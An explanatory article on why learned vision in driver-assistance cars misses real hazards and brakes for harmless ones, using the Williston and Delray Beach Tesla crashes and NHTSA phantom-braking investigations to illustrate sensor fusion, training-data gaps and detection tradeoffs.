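# Why learned vision in cars misses obvious hazards and brakes for harmless objects

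## How a car's vision system decides that something is in the way

A car that brakes or steers by itself depends on a perception system, the sensors and software that turn raw signals into a description of the car's surroundings. Engineers train much of this software on examples rather than writing rules for it. The system can miss a real hazard or report one that isn't there, and attempts to reduce one of these errors tend to increase the other.

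Both errors were on record by the end of 2016. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot feature to steer and hold its speed ran into the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, in clear daylight. The car did not brake, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found no record that the car's automation had identified the truck, according to the accident report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Tesla described the opposite problem that September, when it wrote in a company post that a bridge over a dip in the road "often looks like a collision course" on radar. CleanTechnica reprinted the post in *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016).

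### From sensor to brake

Suppose a trailer blocks the lane 100 metres ahead of a car doing 65 mph, or 29 metres per second. According to the NTSB, the Williston car's cruise control could slow it at up to half the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, the car would need about 86 metres to stop, which leaves 14 metres, or half a second, for the system to detect the trailer and apply the brakes. Braking as hard as the tyres allow would leave perhaps a second more.

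Cameras are the main sensor in most designs. They record colour, texture and fine detail, which makes them the best sensors for telling one kind of object from another. A single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer it from context and from visual patterns learned in training, as Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *All You Need for Object Detection*. An unfamiliar scene can therefore cause errors in judging both what an object is and how far away it is. A camera is also what Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, calls a passive sensor. It relies on light from other sources, so darkness or a low sun can leave little usable detail in the image.

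Lidar sends out its own laser pulses and times the reflections. A pulse that returns after two thirds of a microsecond has travelled to something 100 metres away and back. Many such measurements make a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of surfaces without colour. A trailer standing side-on to the car should appear as a wall of points at one distance, whatever its paint. Lidar is weakest in bad weather. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues rate it "poor" in heavy rain, fog and snow in their comparison table, although they write elsewhere in the same survey that it works reliably in those conditions. The table is probably the better guide, since Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, also rank radar above lidar in such weather.

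Radar works in the dark. It sends out radio waves and measures distance and, through the Doppler effect (the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something moving), speed. But Doppler gives only radial speed, the part directly towards or away from the sensor, as Wu and colleagues point out. A trailer crossing at right angles has almost no radial speed relative to the road, so the radar registers it as closing at the car's own speed, just as it does a bridge. Height would distinguish the two, but traditional automotive radar does not measure it. *Depth-aware Fusion Method based on Image and 4D Radar Spectrum* (2025) lists only distance, Doppler speed and horizontal angle as the outputs of such radar. The trailer and the bridge can therefore both register as a large, stationary piece of metal straight ahead. Even the concave bottom of a soda can on the road may look like a big and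 dangerous object, according to Tesla in Fortune (2016). Newer "4D" radars measure height, though imperfectly.

Radar signal processing typically compares each echo with the noise around it and discards the weak ones before any learned program receives them. Wu and colleagues note that no later stage can then use these echoes. Pedestrians are probably most at risk from this, because they reflect radio waves weakly, according to *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

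Next, the detector, a trained program, marks where objects are in the sensor data and gives each one a class and a confidence score. For example, it might draw a box around part of an image and label it "truck, 0.85". Sensor fusion combines such evidence from several sensors into one judgement. The NTSB found that on the Williston car, if the camera detected something in the path that the software could not classify as a vehicle, emergency braking required the radar to detect it too. Suppose a camera finds 90% of obstacles, a radar finds 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring both to detect an object removes most false alarms but misses 28% of real obstacles. Accepting a detection from either sensor misses only 2% but keeps the false alarms from both. Many newer systems avoid choosing between these rules by merging the sensors' data inside the network before detecting objects, but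 the network must still resolve conflicting evidence.

Tracking links detections over time to estimate where an object is going. It can recover the sideways movement that Doppler doesn't measure, but it needs several frames. The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns faced this problem in the 1990s, when his camera-only cars drove on European motorways at up to 130 km/h. Miller writes that the cars measured distance by comparing successive frames, which was dangerously slow when another car cut in. Sensors are faster now, but a lidar that scans ten times a second still completes only five scans in the half second described above.

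Prediction extends the track into the future, often on an overhead map of the scene. Even when detection is perfect, this step can easily go wrong for a crossing trailer, because the trailer may or may not have cleared the lane by the time the car arrives. Planning then picks a path and a speed, and actuators operate the brakes and steering. An error at any stage can cause the car to keep driving when it should stop.

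### How a detector learns a boundary that nobody wrote

Training starts with examples that people have labelled, usually by drawing a box around each vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and naming it. The detector is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given an image, it produces a score for each class. A formula called the loss then measures how far the output is from the label. If a person labelled an object "truck" and the network gives "truck" a score of *p*, a common choice of loss is −ln *p*: a score of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 costs 2.3. (A further term penalises boxes in the wrong place.) For each weight *w*, the training program works out how the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and then moves *w* a small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces the loss:

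*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Training repeats this many times over the whole collection of examples. The finished weights divide all possible images into those that score high for "truck" and those that do not. The boundary between them comes from the examples rather than from an engineer, so no line of code makes a white trailer seen from the side count as a truck. Where there were few examples, the boundary could be almost anywhere.

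Training does little to improve a network's performance in rare situations because the loss is an average. If side-on trailers make up one example in 100,000, a network can get every one of them badly wrong with almost no effect on the loss. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues describe driving data as long-tailed because the moments that matter most, such as near-collisions and pedestrians crossing in poor light, seldom appear in it. The training distribution, the range of situations from which the examples came, therefore has the fewest examples where drivers most need help. A network may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

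The labels cause a further problem. A conventional detector has a fixed list of classes, and its training treats anything unlabelled as background. If nobody labelled a fallen ladder in the training images, the loss treats it the same way as the road surface and the sky.

### Counting the two errors

A false negative is a real hazard that the system does not report. A false positive is a reported hazard where there is none. Suppose engineers test a detector on 10,000 road scenes, of which 100 contain a real obstacle in the car's path, and get these (invented) counts:

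| | Obstacle in the path | Path clear |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports an obstacle | 90 | 30 (false positives) |
| Detector reports nothing | 10 (false negatives) | 9,870 |

The detector finds 90 of the 100 real objects, a detection rate of 90%. On clear roads it raises a false alarm in only 30 of 9,900 scenes, about 0.3%. Yet a quarter of its 120 reports are false because only one scene in a hundred contains a hazard. On real roads, hazards are far rarer than that.

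The counts depend on the confidence threshold, the score above which the system treats a detection as real and acts on it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove some of the 30 false alarms along with some of the 90 correct detections, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The counts also depend on what one counts as an error. If a detector misses a trailer in one camera frame and finds it in the next, the miss counts as an error, but tracking can bridge the gap and the car may brake just the same. Missing the trailer in every frame has a much worse result, and a detector with a high detection rate per frame could still do either.

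### What a person brings to the same scene

A human driver can see that the trailer is in the way without having seen one at that angle before. People know that objects are solid, that a large object across the road blocks it, and that a child who walks behind a parked van is still there. They also know that an object can be dangerous even if they can't identify it, so they would brake without knowing whether the shape ahead was a trailer, a billboard or a piece of a barn.

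A detector cannot account for solidity, hidden objects or unnamed dangers unless its designers build in that ability or training happens to produce it. A class label does not specify whether an object is solid. When an object goes out of view, it disappears from the detector's output, and the system keeps track of it only if the tracker maintains an estimate of it for a while. The agreement rule on the 2015 Tesla was an attempt to handle unnamed dangers by letting the car brake for unclassified objects if both sensors detected them. Some newer systems predict which parts of space are occupied without first identifying what occupies them.

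A learned system might still acquire such abilities. Larger networks trained on much more data behave as if they had some of them, but it is hard to know which ones, and whether they would work in a scene that nobody tested.

### Who is driving when the system misses

The consequences of a miss depend on the kind of system. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when it predicts a collision, whoever is driving. On the Williston car, it activated only once the software determined that a frontal collision was unavoidable, mainly to make the crash less severe. If AEB misses a trailer, drivers are no worse off than in a car without it, as long as they weren't relying on it. But a false positive interrupts a driver who was doing fine.

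Driver assistance, or Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering society SAE International, steers and controls speed while a person must watch and take over when needed. A miss is often harmless if the person is watching, but people are poor at monitoring automation, as the NTSB concluded from decades of research. A product's name is not a reliable guide to its level. For example, NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, described Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (Supervised) as a partial automation system in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026).

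At Levels 3 to 5, the system itself monitors the road. At Level 3, a person must still take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving within set limits, and there may be nobody in the driver's seat when it misses an obstacle.

Those limits make up the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a system is designed. The NTSB argued that the idea matters at Level 2 as well. If a steering system cannot detect crossing traffic, its maker can restrict it to motorways without junctions and program it not to switch on elsewhere. In 2016 Tesla's manual advised drivers to observe limits of this kind, but the software did not enforce them. The design domain, which people write down, differs from the training distribution, which is whatever the data contained. A scene on a permitted road on a clear afternoon can therefore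 be well within the design domain but outside the training distribution.

### Designs in use in 2026

The chain of separate stages described above is the classical design, and the companies with the most advanced systems have partly moved away from it. The robotaxi company Waymo now uses one large model with three parts, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The first is a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to detect objects. The second is a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) that handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, where the car should turn round. The third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate layer on board checks that path before the car follows it. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show the same three-part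 model.

Tesla dropped radar in favour of cameras alone, a change NHTSA dates to 2021. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has described a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs the car's controls.

The contrast is smaller than the marketing suggests. In end-to-end training, error signals from the final driving decision flow back through every part of the network, and Waymo trains its parts this way too, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. But engineers can inspect more of Waymo's model because it still produces a list of objects. A tester who knows what was in a scene can look for the trailer in that list. If a network outputs only steering and braking, the tester can count the times the car failed to brake,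 but can't tell from that output whether the network missed the trailer or detected it and predicted that it would be gone by the time the car arrived.

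## Trucks crossing the road at Williston and Delray Beach

On 1 March 2019, near Delray Beach, also in Florida, a second Tesla on Autopilot, newer than the one at Williston, drove under a truck crossing its path. It did not brake either. This crash happened in the dark and was recorded on video, so it is useful for checking what people had said about the Williston crash.

### The two crashes

At Williston, the truck came from the opposite direction and turned left across the Tesla's side of a divided highway. The Model S struck the right side of the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and passed underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed the driver, and the car travelled another 910 feet. According to the NTSB report, the driver raised the cruise speed to 74 mph 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, and the car recorded no further action from him. The cruise control had detected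 a vehicle ahead seven times earlier in the trip, so it was evidently working, but it detected none in the last 1 minute 35 seconds.

Two estimates suggest that the truck was visible long enough for the car to stop, but the record doesn't show exactly when the truck entered the car's lane. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of defect investigation PE16-007, estimates that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. A car doing 74 mph covers 33 metres per second, so by this estimate it was at least 232 metres away when the truck came into view. Braking at half the acceleration of gravity (0.5 g), the limit of the cruise control, takes 112 metres from that speed. That leaves 120 metres, or 3.6 seconds, to detect the truck and decide to brake. The NTSB used the slope of the road to estimate a longer distance of 1,132 feet (345 metres) and a time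 of up to 10.4 seconds. Data from the truck's engine computer might have helped show when it entered the lane, but the truck moved the next day, and some of the data from the time of the crash became unavailable.

At Delray Beach, the truck came out of a farm's driveway before dawn, slowed at a stop sign without stopping, and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that a Model 3 going 69 mph hit the trailer just behind its midpoint. The driver had switched on Autopilot's steering less than ten seconds before the crash. The trailer's lower edge was 3.6 feet above the road, so the car went under it and lost its roof, as at Williston, and the driver died.

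These figures give a rough estimate of when the truck blocked the lane. The truck was 68 feet long, including a 53-foot trailer, so the car struck it about 42 feet behind the front bumper. At 11 mph the truck took 2.6 seconds to move that far, so the car was about 80 metres away when the truck's bumper crossed the car's path. Stopping from 69 mph at 0.5 g takes 97 metres, so a car that began braking at that instant would still have hit the trailer, at about 29 mph. Braking at 0.8 g, near the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, takes 61 metres and would have left 0.6 seconds to detect the truck.

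So a system that waits until a crossing truck is in the lane has almost no time left. To brake earlier, it must predict that the truck won't stop, which risks false positives. The NTSB counted 34 side roads and driveways along five miles of this highway, so a car at 69 mph passes one about every eight seconds. Guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles a day went through its gate. Most of them presumably give way to traffic, so cars that braked whenever a truck rolled up to the stop sign would usually be braking unnecessarily.

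### What the records contain

No images of the Williston crash survive. The pictures investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event. Nothing in the 53 recorded variables that Tesla supplied indicates that the automation identified the truck. This could be because the camera software missed the trailer, the radar missed it, or the radar picked it up and later software discarded the echo. Only Tesla had the tools to read the data, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could verify such records independently of the manufacturer.

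The Delray Beach evidence is better. Tesla gave investigators about six seconds of video from the forward camera and still images from all eight of the car's cameras, so they could see what was in front of the car. They still depended on Tesla to learn what the software did with those images.

Tesla's account of the Williston crash changed over a few weeks. Its post of 30 June 2016, which appears in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), attributed the lack of braking to the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. Within days, Tesla added, in a statement in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, that the trailer's radar signature would have looked much like that of an overhead sign. Associated Press' *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016) says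 that by the end of July, Tesla was telling US Senate staff it had two main theories. Either both sensors failed to spot the truck, or the camera missed it and the computer treated the radar signal as false, possibly as an overpass or a sign. This report relied on one unnamed person's description of a private meeting, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, Tesla had stated the overhead-sign explanation as fact while its engineers still considered it one of two possibilities.

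### A white trailer against a bright sky

The NTSB places the sun high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem, so it is very unlikely that the sun shone into the lens. Contrast could still have been low, because a sunlit white panel can be nearly as bright as the sky behind it. Camera software that depends on the edge between the two would then have little contrast to detect. Without the images, nobody can measure how strong that edge was.

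Tesla pointed out in its statement that the driver hadn't noticed the trailer either. This is weak evidence that the trailer was hard to see, because the NTSB concluded that he was not paying attention to the road.

The Delray Beach crash is harder to reconcile with Tesla's 2016 explanation. It happened at 6:17 a.m., four minutes before civil twilight began, so the sky was not bright, and the road had no lighting near the junction. The trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge and amber marker lights, which were clearly visible when investigators inspected it with the lighting on. Darkness causes problems for cameras too, but not the ones Tesla described.

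NHTSA also ran track tests soon after the Williston crash, using a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300. Both cars avoided most collisions with a vehicle ahead of them, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed in front of it or turned across its path. The sky may well have made things worse at Williston, but the tests suggest that a 2015 Model S could easily have failed to respond to crossing traffic even if the sky had played no part.

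### Software built for the backs of vehicles

After news of the crash, Mobileye, which made the car's camera chip, said that automatic emergency braking meant rear-end collision avoidance. Its spokesman Dan Galves told Electrek that current systems were not meant to act on a vehicle crossing from the side. In heavily redacted answers to NHTSA, Tesla similarly wrote that it had designed its warning and braking functions for vehicles moving in the same general direction as the car, and had validated them for front-to-rear collisions.

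Tesla was not unusual in this respect. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none indicated that its AEB through the 2016 model year was meant to brake for crossing vehicles. The best-established part of the explanation is that AEB was built for rear-end collisions. The NTSB accepted this too, concluding that the automation was not designed to identify the crossing truck and did not do so.

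This explanation is still incomplete because it doesn't cover why another function of the Model S also missed the trailer. In the same exchange with Electrek, Tesla said that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for any interruption of the "ground plane" (the road surface ahead) that matched a consistent radar signature. NHTSA likewise notes that with cruise control on, the system was supposed to avoid stationary objects in the car's path.

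The training data may be part of the reason the system missed the truck. The Mobileye chip classified targets using a large collection of images of vehicles from the rear, and NHTSA says that the side of a tractor-trailer would not count as a "true" target in it. A long flat panel with a gap beneath it looks very different from the back of a car. NHTSA established what the training images showed, but it did not run the detector on images of the crash because there were none. It is therefore very plausible, but not confirmed, that the training data contributed to this miss.

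The gap under the trailer may also have made the trailer harder to detect. In a camera image, the road continues between the trailer's wheels. A program that looks for interruptions in the road surface could find few, because most of the trailer is above the road. Tesla mentioned the trailer's high ride height in the passage of its post that the University of Waterloo quotes, but only to explain why the car passed underneath. Neither agency tested whether the gap affected detection.

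Fortune (2016) reported a related suggestion, that a radar in the car's nose might have a blind spot for high obstacles. It cited a warning from Tesla that the car might not detect objects "hanging from the ceiling", though this seems to be about garages rather than highways. Geometry counts against a blind spot as the main cause. If the radar sits half a metre above the road and the trailer's lower edge is at 1.1 metres, as at Delray Beach, that edge is only a third of a degree above the radar's horizontal from 100 metres away. The angle grows to about 3.4 degrees at 10 metres, where a narrow beam might start to miss the trailer, but by then the car is a third of a second from impact. The suggestion also conflicts with Tesla's overhead-sign account, which requires the radar to have received an echo.

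### When camera and radar must agree

The overhead-sign account matters because, according to NHTSA's report, Tesla's system needed the camera and radar to agree before it would brake automatically. The NTSB's version limits this requirement to unclassified objects, but the system still would not have braked without the radar for a trailer that the camera did not recognise.

Such a rule has a good reason behind it. Let *f* be the chance that a sensor reports a hazard when it meets something harmless, and *m* the chance that it misses a real hazard, with *c* for the camera and *r* for the radar. If their errors are independent, requiring agreement gives

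false positives = *f*c × *f*r

misses = 1 − (1 − *m*c)(1 − *m*r)

Multiplying the sensors' small false-positive rates gives a much smaller one, so false positives almost vanish. But the miss rates nearly add up, because the system now misses an object if either sensor does. The table shows this with invented figures. Each car passes the same 100,000 harmless objects, such as signs and cans. The camera misses 1% of vehicles seen from behind and the radar misses 5%, but for crossing trailers the camera misses 60% and the radar 70%.

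| Rule for braking | False brakings per 100,000 harmless objects | Vehicles missed from behind | Crossing trailers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 100 | 1% | 60% |
| Radar alone | 2,000 | 5% | 70% |
| Both must agree | 2 | 6% | 88% |
| Either is enough | 2,098 | 0.05% | 42% |

Requiring agreement cuts false brakings by a factor of 50 compared with using the camera alone, but makes misses from behind six times as common. An engineer might accept that tradeoff, since the driver is supposed to be watching and sudden braking for a sign can itself cause a crash. But tests on only the backs of vehicles would not reveal that the same rule misses nearly nine in ten trailers, as the last column shows.

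Real errors are not independent. Tesla designed both sensor systems for traffic moving in the car's own direction, so a crossing trailer is probably hard for both to detect. If their misses overlapped completely, the agreement rule would miss 70% of trailers rather than 88%. A rule that accepted either sensor would miss 60%, the same as the camera alone. With overlap, the agreement rule therefore misses fewer trailers, but dropping it would also save fewer people.

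Tesla told the NTSB that in the Delray Beach crash, its vision system did not "consistently detect and track" the truck as an object or threat, and that no camera detection ever matched a radar detection. The word "consistently" suggests that the camera software may have detected the truck intermittently. If so, a system that needed only a camera detection to brake might have responded, though false alarms also tend to appear as a few scattered detections. The statement does not make clear whether the radar detected the trailer at all. The NTSB attributed this account to Tesla and did not reproduce the failure itself.

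Concern about false positives had shaped crossing-traffic braking well before Tesla sold a car with Autopilot. A 2011 report from a NHTSA-sponsored industry project, quoted in NHTSA's closing report, found that no configuration of the AEB systems tested responded reliably to vehicles crossing straight ahead, usually because the systems recognised the target very late or not at all. The 2011 report predicted that such braking was a long way off, partly because it was difficult to balance against "undesirable false activation". NHTSA wrote that the makers of the 2016 Tesla and Mercedes systems designed their object classification to avoid unnecessary braking.

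Tesla planned to loosen the agreement rule. Four months after Williston, Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced that radar could become a primary sensor, with no need for the camera to confirm what it found. At first, cars would brake only mildly on radar alone, and only once data showed that false braking would be rare. They would brake at full force only when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision, a threshold set that high because of bridges and overhead signs. Yet in the Delray Beach investigation, where the crossing trailer had again produced no match, Tesla still described emergency braking that required both sensors to agree. Either the change never reached that function on the Model 3 or Tesla reversed it.

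### No defect, according to NHTSA

NHTSA closed its investigation of 43,781 Teslas in January 2017. It had identified no defect in the design or performance of AEB or Autopilot, and no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed. The report adds that closing the investigation "does not constitute a finding" that no safety-related defect exists, though many people have taken it as one.

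NHTSA could conclude that the braking worked "as designed" because Tesla had designed it for rear-end collisions, and this crash was not one. By this standard, a perception system can miss a trailer in broad daylight without being defective, as long as its maker never undertook to detect trailers from the side. NHTSA also considered whether Tesla had foreseen inattentive drivers, and judged that it had addressed the unreasonable risks. It added that crashes with airbag deployment had fallen by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. That figure covers all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars were while steering themselves.

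The NTSB, which cannot order recalls, investigated why the Williston crash happened. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. During 37 minutes of Autopilot use on that trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

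After Delray Beach the NTSB went further. It named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying such limits as contributing causes. Tesla's manual advised against using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, but the software allowed it. Neither statement of probable cause lists the failure to detect the trailer. Both agencies treated blindness to crossing traffic as a known limitation of the technology, but they disagreed about how much a manufacturer must do to protect drivers from it. This seems a reasonable way to handle a limitation that everyone in the industry knew about, but the driver had bought the car without access to NHTSA's survey.

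### Crossing traffic since then

In 2016 Galves said that Mobileye's systems would detect vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018, and that Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, would include this from 2020. But in January 2020 the NTSB wrote that the AEB and collision-warning systems then on sale were still designed and tested for vehicles travelling along the same path as the car.

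The fusion rule has changed more clearly. A Tesla without radar cannot require confirmation from radar, so it depends entirely on its cameras and the network that processes their images. Companies that kept several sensors have largely stopped using a simple vote among them. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Electrek quoted in a later dispute over Elon Musk's objections to radar and lidar, argued that fusion is about combining two sensors' data into a better estimate than either could produce alone, not about the sensors disagreeing.

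A small example shows how. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 contains an obstacle in the lane. The camera returns a faint signal that is 50 times likelier with an obstacle than without one, and the radar returns one that is 100 times likelier. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by both factors, as long as the signals are otherwise unrelated:

(1 ÷ 999) × 50 × 100 ≈ 5

Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of about 83%. The camera's signal alone would give 5% and the radar's 9%, so a rule that needed each sensor to reach 50% separately would not brake. Combining the signals improves on that agreement rule, but it can't supply evidence that the sensors lack. If an overhead sign is just as likely as a trailer to produce a given radar echo, the echo's factor is 1 and the estimate stays at the camera's 5%.

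Some safety tests now cover crossing vehicles. Euro NCAP added a scenario in 2020 in which the car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, and another in 2023 in which a vehicle crosses straight in front of the car. Cars on sale in Europe in 2025 and 2026 can therefore earn credit for braking in these situations, which no manufacturer in NHTSA's survey offered in 2016. The US AEB standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024 covers vehicles ahead and pedestrians but has no test for crossing vehicles.

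There is little public evidence on how often current cars brake for a crossing trailer at highway speed. Euro NCAP's target is a soft dummy shaped like a passenger car, with a body that reaches almost to the road, and the tests take place at town speeds. A car could do well in all of these tests without ever encountering a flat panel 3.6 feet off the ground at 69 mph.

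## Braking for bridges, signs and shadows

A looser agreement rule might have given the Williston car a better chance of stopping for the trailer. It would also have made the car more likely to brake for bridges and road signs that it could safely drive under. Sudden slowing with no real obstacle ahead is called phantom braking. It can cause rear-end crashes, and drivers who get fed up with it may stop using the system.

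### Why a bridge can look like an obstacle

Metal reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light, while wood and painted plastic let most of them through, as Tesla explained in its 2016 post about making radar a primary sensor. A steel sign above the road can easily produce a stronger echo than a wooden crate in the lane, so echo strength is a poor guide to danger.

Conventional car radar doesn't measure height, so it can't tell the sign from the crate that way either. Suppose a bridge has 5 metres of clearance and the car's radar sits half a metre above the road. From 100 metres away on a flat road, the underside of the bridge is only 2.6 degrees above the radar's horizontal.

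Even a perfect measurement of height would not always be enough. The car needs to know how high the bridge is above the road beneath it, but a sensor measures height relative to the car. If the road is level under the car and then drops 4 metres before a bridge with 5 metres of clearance, the underside of the bridge is only 1 metre above the level of the road under the car. That is slightly lower than the edge of the trailer at Delray Beach. A crest has a similar effect, because a car climbing towards it points upwards, so a sign just beyond it can be directly in line with the car. Tesla wrote that neither its navigation data nor the height from GPS was accurate enough to show whether the car would pass underneath. The car cannot wait for the slope under it to change, because by then it is too late to brake.

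Makers of radar cruise control had a simple way around this problem. Software can identify stationary echoes by comparing their Doppler speed with the speedometer reading, and give them little or no weight. This filters out bridges, signs and soda cans. It has little downside if the system is only meant to follow moving traffic, but it also filters out stopped vehicles, such as a fire engine parked in the lane.

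### Lists of known structures, and better sensors

In 2016, Tesla planned to use stationary radar echoes but learn which ones to ignore. Its new software extracted six times as many objects from the same radar and compared snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart to separate real objects from stray reflections. For bridges and signs, it relied on data from other Teslas. At first, the cars would only record the positions of stationary objects. Each car's computer would compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, with or without Autopilot on, Tesla would add its location to a "geocoded whitelist". The Drive described the aim as distinguishing an overhead sign from a truck crossing the car's path.

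This is a clever solution because radar false alarms repeat. The same bridge returns nearly the same echo to every car, and drivers label it as harmless by not braking. But a new sign gantry would not be on the list until enough Teslas had passed it. A truck that broke down under a listed bridge would return an echo from almost the same place as the bridge, and Tesla did not explain in the post how the car would tell them apart.

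Imaging radar, which measures height, can separate a truck's echo from that of the bridge above it if the antenna is large enough. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the size of its antenna. Car radars typically use waves about 3.9 millimetres long. If the truck's echo comes from 3 metres below the bridge's, the two are 0.03 radians apart at a distance of 100 metres, so the antenna must be about 13 centimetres tall. Designers can get the same effect by combining the signals of many small transmitters and receivers. The radar still needs the shape of the road ahead, from a map or another sensor, to handle a dip.

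Stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side, can supply that shape. Each point in the scene appears in a slightly different position in the two images, and the shift depends on its distance:

shift in pixels = *f* × *B* ÷ *Z*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras and *Z* is the distance to the point. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 100 metres away shifts by 6 pixels.

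The same measurement separates shadows from solid objects. If the cameras are 1.4 metres above a flat road, the top of a 1-metre-high obstacle 100 metres away lines up in the image with a patch of road 350 metres away. That patch would shift by only 1.7 pixels between the cameras' images, less than the obstacle would, so the software can tell whether a dark shape stands on the road or lies flat on it without recognising what it is. This works only with more than one camera and enough texture to match the images.

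### Teslas that slowed for nothing

In February 2022, months after Tesla began dropping radar, NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners had complained that the cars slowed unexpectedly while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. The agency's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and about 25,900 incidents in all, not counting duplicates. If each incident involved a different car, about one car in 27 was affected.

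At highway speed, the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. Drivers reported no vehicle ahead in the lane that could explain the braking, and many described sunny weather with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override it. NHTSA identified no collisions.

According to NHTSA, some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. The agency did not claim that the switch caused the braking, but it plausibly could have. A shadow returns no radar echo, so a car that needs radar confirmation would not brake for one, but a car with only cameras could. A list of locations would help little, since shadows move with the sun and disappear under cloud.

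Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected slowing. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June. Complaint counts are an unreliable measure of how often cars brake. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage. Owners may also stop reporting a fault once they are used to it. Still, three reports from 695,000 cars is so few that the software very likely improved. The closing report has no figures on whether the cars now miss more real obstacles, so it is unclear whether Tesla made the system more accurate or just less sensitive.

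NHTSA closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and did not require Tesla to do anything. As with the Williston investigation, it added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

### False braking in heavy trucks

The danger to the vehicle behind depends largely on how much speed the braking vehicle loses. If the following driver brakes equally hard but starts one reaction time later, the gap shrinks by

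speed lost × reaction time

If a car loses 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between them shrinks by 10 metres. Two vehicles travelling 1.5 seconds apart at 65 mph have about 44 metres between them, so an attentive driver has plenty of room. But if the vehicle in front brakes to a stop, the gap shrinks by the full 44 metres.

NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes an investigation, EA25006, of about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks that Daimler Trucks North America built for the 2017 to 2022 model years. NHTSA reviewed 347 reports of emergency braking with no apparent obstruction. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. But in some of the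 original 18 complaints, the truck stopped completely in its lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*.

Per vehicle, the Tesla investigation has nearly 27 times as many reports as the Daimler one, yet only the Daimler reports include crashes. This may be partly because of the size of the slowdowns, and partly because of reporting habits, if truck drivers and fleet owners tend to report only serious incidents. NHTSA treated the Tesla problem as separate from AEB because it occurred only while cruise control or a driver-assistance feature was on.

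The rate of false braking seems to depend heavily on the system's design. NHTSA found that three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system failed at similar rates, while Wabco's OnGuard system, on the same truck models from the same years, had a significantly lower rate of claims. This suggests that AEB on a truck does not have to brake falsely as often as Detroit Assurance did. A fair comparison would also need the rate at which each system missed real obstacles, because a less sensitive system would also have fewer false activations.

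Truckers who commented on a proposal to require AEB on heavy vehicles reported false braking for the shadows of overpasses and for guardrails on curves. A guardrail on the outside of a curve is straight ahead of the truck until the truck turns, so a radar system could easily mistake it for an obstacle in the truck's path. Radar can't detect shadows, so in a truck that uses radar to decide when to brake, the overpass itself may trigger the braking, and the driver may blame the shadow because it is visible on the road.

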